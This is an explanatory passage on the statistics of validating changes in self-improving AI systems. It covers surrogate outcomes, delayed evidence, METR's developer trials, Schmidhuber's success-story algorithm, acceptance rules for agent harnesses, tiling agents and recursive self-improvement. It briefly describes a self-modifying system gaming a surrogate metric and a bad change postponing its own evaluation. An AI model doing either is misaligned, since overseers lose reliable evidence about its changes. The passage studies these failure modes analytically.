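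Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them with an index based on records from three others. With six quarters of data, the index came close to the programme's measured nine-year effect on employment. The standard error was also 35% lower than with the real nine-year outcomes, equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many participants. The index is more precise because it leaves out what happened to people later for unrelated reasons.

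*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success in business. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. By contrast, a policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months didn't detectably beat the existing policy.

A surrogate can fail badly when a change affects the outcome other than through the surrogate. Suppose a support agent's real goal is for problems to still be solved after 30 days, and the surrogate is whether the agent closes the complaint on the first day. In old records, 80% of problems closed on the first day stay solved, compared with 55% of the others. The candidate closes more complaints on the first day, but partly by giving up on hard problems.

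| | Closed on the first day | Of these, still solved | Of the others, still solved | Solved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Candidate, as the index predicts | 68% | 80% | 55% | 72% |
| Candidate, in reality | 68% | 75% | 55% | 68.6% |

The index predicts a gain of two points, but the candidate really loses 1.4. The test is also misleadingly precise because the index, which takes only two values, 80% and 55%, varies much less than the real outcome. About 440 trials of each version are therefore enough to "confirm" the gain. Sigerson and colleagues warn about this effect, which is strongest when the early measurements explain little of the final outcome.

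A change can improve the surrogate but worsen the outcome, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can happen even if the change affects the outcome only through the surrogates. For example, easy problems close quickly and stay solved. If the old records don't show which problems were easy, the index counts the effect of easiness as an effect of fast closing, and so overestimates the benefit of closing complaints faster.

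Early results do sometimes reverse in practice. Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including those against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After one month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months.

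Most experts at the workshop considered reversals rare. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. They also found that a simple surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself, is often hard to improve on. But a two-month test would miss an effect that takes two years to appear, and companies run long experiments on only a few selected changes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

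A self-modifying system is also a harder case than a typical product change, because it may search directly for changes that raise the surrogate. In one workshop participant's example, past experiments show that activity after seven days predicts activity after 60. A team can then send every user a notification on the seventh day, which raises the early measure but stops it from predicting the later one. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments.

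### Evidence that is already old

A delay does more harm when conditions are changing. Suppose a candidate is two points better than the incumbent when the trials run, but its advantage shrinks by 0.1 points a day. By the time the results arrive 30 days later, the candidate is one point worse. If the system adopts it and takes another 30 days to discover the mistake, the candidate will be four points worse. Running more trials or averaging over a shorter window can't help, because even the newest result reflects conditions from 30 days ago.

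If the gain instead wanders randomly, typically by 0.3 points a day, the delay adds a typical error of about 1.6 points, which the tester can't remove by extrapolating a trend.

Surrogates shorten the wait, but the tester still has to rely on old data. To learn how a measurement after one week predicts an outcome after one year, the tester needs records of cases that began at least a year ago, so even recent measurements may be interpreted with a formula based on old cases.

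Trials of AI tools for programmers have run into this difficulty. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Narrowing that interval to two percentage points either side of the estimate would take roughly 85 times as many independent tasks.

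METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now worked 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include no effect. But if these are 95% intervals and the two trials are independent, the returning developers' result differs from the first trial's by about 2.4 standard errors, so the first trial's result had probably gone out of date within a year.

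The second trial also became harder to run because developers had come to value AI tools. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to work without them, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR thinks the trial therefore underestimates the speedup, and it describes the data as very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown. Lower pay probably made the selection bias worse. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial had already admitted to holding back important or daunting tasks. The same developer thought it would be a mistake to cite that trial's result three months later.

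A questionnaire is much faster. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that these estimates are too high, and its own staff, who know how far such estimates have differed from measurements in the past, gave the lowest ones. Self-reports are also a surrogate, and METR's earlier trial showed that they can be quite unreliable.

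### Outcomes that belong to several changes

If a system changes every day and outcomes take 30 days to arrive, 30 versions may have contributed to the latest month's results. The simplest solution is to record which version handled each task. This works for a complaint that one version handles from start to finish, but not for a customer's decision to leave after dozens of conversations with different versions.

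*Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) covers the case where the system receives only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each period, with no record of which actions earned them. The paper proves that in a stable world the delay still only adds to the regret, as long as the system is given the average delay or a limit on it. A system can separate the versions by using each one for much longer than the delay, so that most of the rewards that arrive in that time belong to the version in use. The tester can ignore the rewards that arrive around a switch. With a 30-day delay, however, this makes decisions even less frequent.

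In *Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2019), each action's reward arrives in parts over several steps, as when one good answer makes a customer slightly more loyal for weeks. The system again sees only the total. Both models assume that an action's reward doesn't depend on the system's other actions. Modifications often violate this assumption. For example, a new tool may be useful only after a later change teaches the agent when to use it.

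When the tester can switch changes on and off independently, they can test several at once without confusing their effects. Suppose the system has ten proposed changes and, for each task, randomly turns each one on or off. Each change is then on for about half the tasks, so the same 12,720 tasks that would test one change can test all ten, and all the results arrive after one 30-day wait.

This design measures each change's average effect across many combinations of the others. To detect that two changes together do two points better or worse than the sum of their separate effects, the tester needs about four times as many tasks, or 51,000. The design also can't test a change that rewrites code added by an earlier change, because without the earlier change there is no code to rewrite.

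Companies sometimes keep a small group of users on an old version while everyone else keeps receiving updates. Comparing the two groups measures the total effect of the updates, including any interactions among them. Sigerson and colleagues say that separating out the long-term effect of each update is an open problem.

### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, handles late and overlapping outcomes by crediting each change with all the reward received since, including reward from later changes that it made possible. It doesn't try to work out which change produced which reward. The Huxley-Gödel Machine later used a similar idea, scoring an agent by how well its descendants perform.

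Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe how it works. Before each change, the system saves what it needs to undo it, together with the time and the total reward so far. At certain checkpoints, it compares the average reward per unit of time since the latest surviving change with the average since the surviving change before that. If the latest average isn't higher, the system undoes the latest change and repeats the comparison with the one before. It stops when the remaining changes satisfy

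R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

Here t is the present time, R(t) is the total reward so far, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of the surviving changes, starting with the oldest.

Suppose a system makes changes A, B and C on days 100, 200 and 300. It earns 1.0 per day before A, 1.2 after A, 1.3 after B and 1.0 after C. A and B both pass their first checkpoints. On day 400, the averages are as follows.

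| Period | Average reward per day |
|---|---|
| Whole life | 1.125 |
| Since A | 1.167 |
| Since B | 1.150 |
| Since C | 1.000 |

The average since C is lower than the average since B, so the system undoes C. The average since B is also lower than the average since A, so the system undoes B as well. It keeps A, because the average since A is higher than the average over the system's whole life. B was probably a good change, but the poor results after C also lowered the average since B.

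This method suits a system that runs only once and can't reset its environment. It works even when the delay before outcomes is unknown, and it counts the time spent on learning and testing, because the system collects less reward during that time. It also keeps re-evaluating old changes, so a change that helped at first can be undone years later. In one experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues gave a system a series of increasingly difficult arithmetic functions to compute. The system learned the hardest one almost perfectly after about 100 million trials. It had modified itself about 500,000 times, and only about 200 of those changes were still in force at the end.

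The weakness is that the only evidence for or against each change is the average reward since it was made, and the rule doesn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. Suppose a system with a 70% success rate handles 1,000 tasks, makes a change and checks it after another 1,000. A change with no effect passes about half the time. A change that lowers the success rate by two points passes about one time in six, and one that raises it by two points fails about as often.

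Later checkpoints catch only some of these mistakes. If the system happened to succeed on only 68.5% of tasks before a useless change, its average will tend back towards 70% afterwards. The change will then probably keep passing, because the system no longer runs the old version and so collects no new results to correct the unlucky early average. The rule also compares an earlier period with a later one, so drift can make even a harmful change look good.

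Schmidhuber (2011) claims in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* that the method learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. The system can do this because it can modify the timing of its checkpoints. But the same noisy comparison decides whether to keep a change to that timing, and a bad change can postpone its own evaluation. The 1997 paper gives no upper limit on the probability of keeping a harmful change, and it says that no reasonable statement can be made about how fast the system will improve.

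## Whether the cost of trials limits repeated self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would bring about an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that no explosion need follow if improvements get harder to find or if research runs short of some input. Trials are one such input, and their cost suggests an argument that repeated self-improvement must slow down:

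1. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many trials.
2. Gains get smaller as the system gets better.
3. Reasoning can't take the place of trials.
4. The supply of trials grows too slowly to make up the difference.

If all four claims are true, each improvement takes longer to confirm than the one before. The question here is how much longer the tests must get. The Statistical Gödel Machine's limit on the total number of acceptances doesn't apply, because it is based on the assumption that tests can't get longer.

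### Two series of shrinking gains

Suppose two systems start with a success rate of 70%, and each gain is half the previous one. The first gains 10 percentage points, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. The second halves its error rate each time, so it gains 15 points, then 7.5, and so on. The table shows how many trials of each version the standard test needs when each version is tested on separate tasks, with a 5% false acceptance rate and 80% power.

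| Step | Gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points | Trials of each version | Error rate halves | Trials of each version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% to 80% | 230 | 70% to 85% | 93 |
| 2 | 80% to 85% | 710 | 85% to 92.5% | 216 |
| 3 | 85% to 87.5% | 2,340 | 92.5% to 96.25% | 464 |
| 4 | 87.5% to 88.75% | 8,280 | 96.25% to 98.125% | 958 |

The number of trials grows by a factor that approaches four in one series and two in the other. The difference comes from the variance of the scores, p(1 − p), which shrinks as the success rate p approaches 100%. The system with fixed gains can never pass 90%, so it keeps failing on at least a tenth of its tasks and its scores stay noisy. In the error-halving series, the noise shrinks along with the gain. If the error rate falls from e to e/2, then

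σ²/Δ² = 6/e − 5

and the test needs 6.18 times that many trials of each version. The same formula gives the 371,000 trials needed to show that a candidate halves a disaster rate of 1 in 10,000.

Both systems improve more slowly over time if trials arrive at a constant rate, but the one with the 90% limit slows much more. With a hundred times as many trials, its distance from the limit falls to about a tenth, while the other system's error rate falls to about a hundredth. A real system could resemble either one, depending on why it still fails. If some tasks are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys, no modification can remove those failures, and they add noise to every later test.

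### Whether gains have to shrink

Gains must eventually shrink on a score that can't exceed 100%. A system that starts at 70% and gains at least two points each time can improve at most 15 times. But the tester can switch to harder tasks. Halving the error rate per step from 2% to 1% raises the success rate on single steps by only one point, but raises it from 36.4% to 60.5% on tasks that require 50 correct steps in a row. Detecting the change takes about 50 of these long tasks for each version, compared with about 1,820 single steps. The total work doesn't fall, though, because 50 long tasks contain 2,500 steps.

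Other measures have no obvious ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computation needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2, released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. If run-to-run noise stays proportional to the value being measured, a given percentage gain takes the same number of runs to detect at every stage. When running times vary by 10%, for example, confirming a 2% speedup takes about 310 runs of each version, whether the program takes an hour or a minute.

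Even so, large gains may become harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Some parts of an AI system also have natural limits. For example, a routine that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only double its speed. As good proposals become rarer, the system has to test more candidates for each success. Finding and confirming a two-point gain takes about 16,900 pairs if one proposal in twenty is good, and about 33,400 if one in forty is.

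### A performance ceiling that depends on the test

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study how far an agent can improve if it adopts only changes that pass a reliable test. They divide a candidate's gain into two parts:

gain = L + (1 − Z) × (average change on solved tasks)

Here Z is the incumbent's failure rate, and L is the part of the overall gain that comes from tasks the incumbent failed. In the running example, suppose that each version always gets the same result on a given task. The candidate solves some tasks that the incumbent failed, and these make up 6% of all tasks, so L is six points. It also fails some tasks that the incumbent solved. These make up 4% of all tasks, or 5.7% of the 70% that the incumbent solved. The gain is then 6 − 0.7 × 5.7, or two points.

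Their acceptance rule, *Two-Gate validation*, sets a minimum τ for L and a maximum δ for the average size of the changes on solved tasks. A candidate passes if its estimates meet both limits and τ − (1 − Z)δ remains positive after allowing for measurement error. The rule therefore treats the whole permitted change on solved tasks as a possible loss. With δ at 6%, the possible loss in the example is 4.2 points, so the candidate can pass if the measurements are precise enough. With δ at 10%, the possible loss is 7 points, which exceeds the 6 points gained, so the candidate fails however many trials the tester runs, although it really loses only 4 points.

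This treatment of losses creates a ceiling. The failed tasks can't contribute more than the distance between the incumbent's expected score J and a perfect score, so the rule can approve a change only if

J < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε

where ε combines several measurement errors. For right-or-wrong scores, J equals 1 − Z, and the ceiling is (1 − ε)/(1 + δ). With δ at 5%, that is 95.2% if measurements are perfect and 92.4% if ε is three points.

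Getting ε that low takes an enormous number of trials. Among the necessary conditions that Cai and colleagues derive, the number of runs of each version per task and the number of recorded tasks must each exceed

(2/Z²) × ln(2/β)

where β is the error probability allowed for the estimate in question. Halving the failure rate therefore quadruples both numbers and multiplies the total number of runs by about 16. One of their illustrative calculations uses 1,000 failed tasks, 2,000 recorded tasks and 20,000 runs of each version per task. Even then, their formulas put ε at about ten points. Once all the errors count, the rule can't approve anything when the measured failure rate is below about 16.5%. Near that rate, testing one candidate takes more than 100 million runs.

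The rule requires so many trials because it measures changes on individual tasks. Two identical versions that each succeed at random 70% of the time will disagree on 42% of single runs, which looks like a large change until the tester averages many runs of each task. An ordinary paired test avoids this problem because chance wins and losses cancel in the overall average. It has no such ceiling, but it doesn't show separately how much the candidate loses on tasks that used to work.

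Cai and colleagues also give a rule that can pass the ceiling. *Measured-margin validation* subtracts the candidate's measured losses, plus an error allowance, instead of the largest permitted change. Suppose the incumbent succeeds on 97% of tasks, δ is 5%, and a candidate fixes half the failures without breaking anything. The original rule subtracts at least 4.85 points from a gain of 1.5 and rejects the candidate. Measured-margin validation accepts it if the total error allowance is below 1.5 points. With the same data and limits, measured-margin validation accepts everything the original rule accepts.

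The alternative still needs more trials as the system approaches a perfect score. Let u be the remaining distance, 1 − J. For a constructed case in which the candidate closes half this distance, Cai and colleagues prove that it is enough for the number of runs per task and the numbers of failed and recorded tasks to grow like 1/u², apart from logarithmic factors. The total number of runs then grows like 1/u⁴. They also prove that any reliable test needs an average of at least Z/(10u) runs of the candidate in the worst case. This is only three runs when Z is 30% and u is one percentage point, so the bound is little help in estimating the actual number. But it grows at the same rate as the error-halving series, where each step takes about twice as many trials as the last.

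Cai and colleagues' experiment shows how too few trials can hold up improvement. They generated 288 modifications of an agent that solves data-science programming problems and compared them with the incumbent on sets of 48 tasks. The target was a contribution of at least five points from failed tasks and an average change of at most 50% on solved ones. Only two modifications passed. In separate tests on sets of 56 tasks, with three runs of each version per task, 95 met the target. Some of them probably did so by luck, and the target is too loose to guarantee an overall gain. But further trials of three rejected modifications confirmed that one raised the success rate on its test set by at least 5.6 points. Its estimated contribution had been 14.6 points, but with so few tasks the lower confidence bound was only 3.8.

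More trials don't help if the system has stopped producing good candidates. Cai and colleagues construct two systems with the same starting version, first improvement and test results. No test of the first improvement could distinguish them, but one improves again while the other proposes only changes that make no difference.

### What can replace a trial

Proof can replace trials for some changes, such as a faster subroutine that provably returns the same answers as the old one, but rarely for changes to learned behaviour.

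Prior knowledge can reduce the number of trials needed even when it proves nothing. Suppose a candidate has either the two-point gain or no gain, and the tester wants to be 95% sure that the gain is real. A tester who starts out sceptical needs more evidence to accept a good candidate.

| Initial probability that the gain is real | Likelihood ratio needed | Average pairs for a good candidate |
|---|---|---|
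| 5% | 361 | 2,930 |
| 50% | 19 | 1,460 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 370 |

A system with good reason to expect the gain can therefore skip most of the trials. But skipping them is justified only if the initial probability is accurate. If a system assigns a 90% probability of success to changes that succeed half the time, it will accept many useless ones.

Simulation is limited instead by the simulator's accuracy. In the running example, 1,540 real pairs measure the gain with a standard error of 0.8 points. A simulator whose estimates of gains are right on average but typically off by 0.8 points for any one change provides as much information as those 1,540 pairs, however many simulated runs the tester carries out. If its typical error is three points, it provides only as much information as about 110 real pairs, which may be enough to confirm a ten-point gain but not a two-point one. As gains shrink,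 the simulator has to become more accurate, and the tester needs real trials to check its accuracy.

Results can also transfer between settings. Developers can test a training method on a small model before using it on a large one, which takes far less computation than testing it on the large model. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that better initial training methods have improved efficiency by about 1.5 times a year for small models but 2.5 times a year for the largest. Small-scale trials can therefore underestimate or miss methods that work best at large scale.

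### Why a system would want reasons as well as trials

A long series of modifications may need more reliability than trials can establish. Suppose a system will make a million changes and must keep the total chance of a disaster below 1%. The risk from each change must then average less than about 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing this would take a record of about 300 million changes without a disaster, which is 300 times as many as the system will make. A sound general argument about its changes could cover all of them at once.

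Research on *tiling agents* looks for such arguments. An agent tiles if the successors it builds preserve its goals and its standards for acting, as identical tiles repeat across a floor. In a logical system where all the agents share the same axioms, an agent trusts its successors if it can prove that their conclusions will be true, according to *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong.

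In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined how Löb's theorem, already a difficulty for the Gödel machine, limits agents that act only on proofs. Such an agent can't, in general, justify trusting a successor that acts on proofs from the same axioms. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would need still weaker ones for its own successor, and later agents would be able to prove less and less.

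An agent could check each of its successor's actions in advance, but then the successor would be of little use. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares use the term *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about a successor whose actions the agent can't predict in detail. A chess player can't predict the moves of a much stronger program but can still have good reasons to expect it to win. A self-improving system likewise needs general reasons to trust a more capable successor.

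Later work has looked for those reasons in probability instead of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he didn't show that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

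These results concern idealised agents. A tiling theorem could give a system reason to trust that its successor will pursue the same goals and judge later changes properly, which no benchmark score can establish. The system would still need trials to find out whether a new prompt solves more customer problems, and evidence that it satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

### Whether the supply of trials can keep up

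Software can run many trials at once, so with enough copies, a benchmark test of 8,280 trials takes no longer than its slowest trial. The constraint is then the amount of computation available. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows by about 3.3 times a year. If the computation available for testing grows equally fast and each trial uses the same amount, the system in the error-halving series can complete about 1.7 steps a year without slowing down, and the system with the 90% limit can complete about 0.9. Harder tasks would reduce both figures because each trial would take longer.

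Extra copies don't create new tasks, and repeated runs of old ones can't fully replace them. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, recommend fresh validation tasks in every round. For K candidates in each of T rounds, with a total error probability of δ, their rule accepts a candidate only if its measured gain exceeds

√(2 × ln(KT/δ)/m)

where m is the number of validation tasks in the round. With one candidate a round for 100 rounds and an error probability of 5%, a measured gain of two points requires 38,000 tasks per round, or 3.8 million altogether. A more efficient test would need far fewer, but still more than most benchmarks contain. If an AI writes the extra tasks itself, the tester has to consider how closely they resemble real ones, as with any simulator.

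Deployment can supply real tasks, and a better system may attract more users. If usage doubles every time the error rate halves, the supply of tasks grows as fast as the error-halving series requires. For the other series, usage would have to quadruple at each step.

Adding users doesn't make slow outcomes appear sooner, so a 30-day wait for each change still allows only about twelve successive changes a year. The wait limits the pace of improvement, but it doesn't slow that pace over time unless later changes have outcomes that take longer to appear.

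Testing time can also limit how much faster research speeds up self-improvement. Suppose designing a change takes nine days and testing it takes one. A system that designs changes a hundred times faster cuts the whole cycle from ten days to about 1.1, but even instant design can't bring it below one day. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up until the work that AI hasn't accelerated limits it.

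They also estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or computing power. In their model, this happens when

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The estimates, which use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of results from many benchmarks, are about 1 for the return to research and about 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms. With these values, the condition requires each additional point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15%.

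Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models had gained 16 points on the index. The best rough estimate is therefore that each point raises productivity by about 9%. An effect of 15% per point would require roughly a tenfold increase over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the effect per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

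The calculation doesn't settle whether trials are the bottleneck. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, but researchers might have managed with fewer experiments. A study of whether more research labour can make up for less experimental computation was inconclusive. The model also measures trials by the computing power they use, so it leaves out the time spent waiting for real-world outcomes.

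The need for trials may limit repeated self-improvement for some kinds of task but not others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research most where results are easy to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and less where checking takes a lot of effort, as in designing a new model architecture. Progress could therefore be rapid in software, games and mathematics but slow in work whose results are harder to check.
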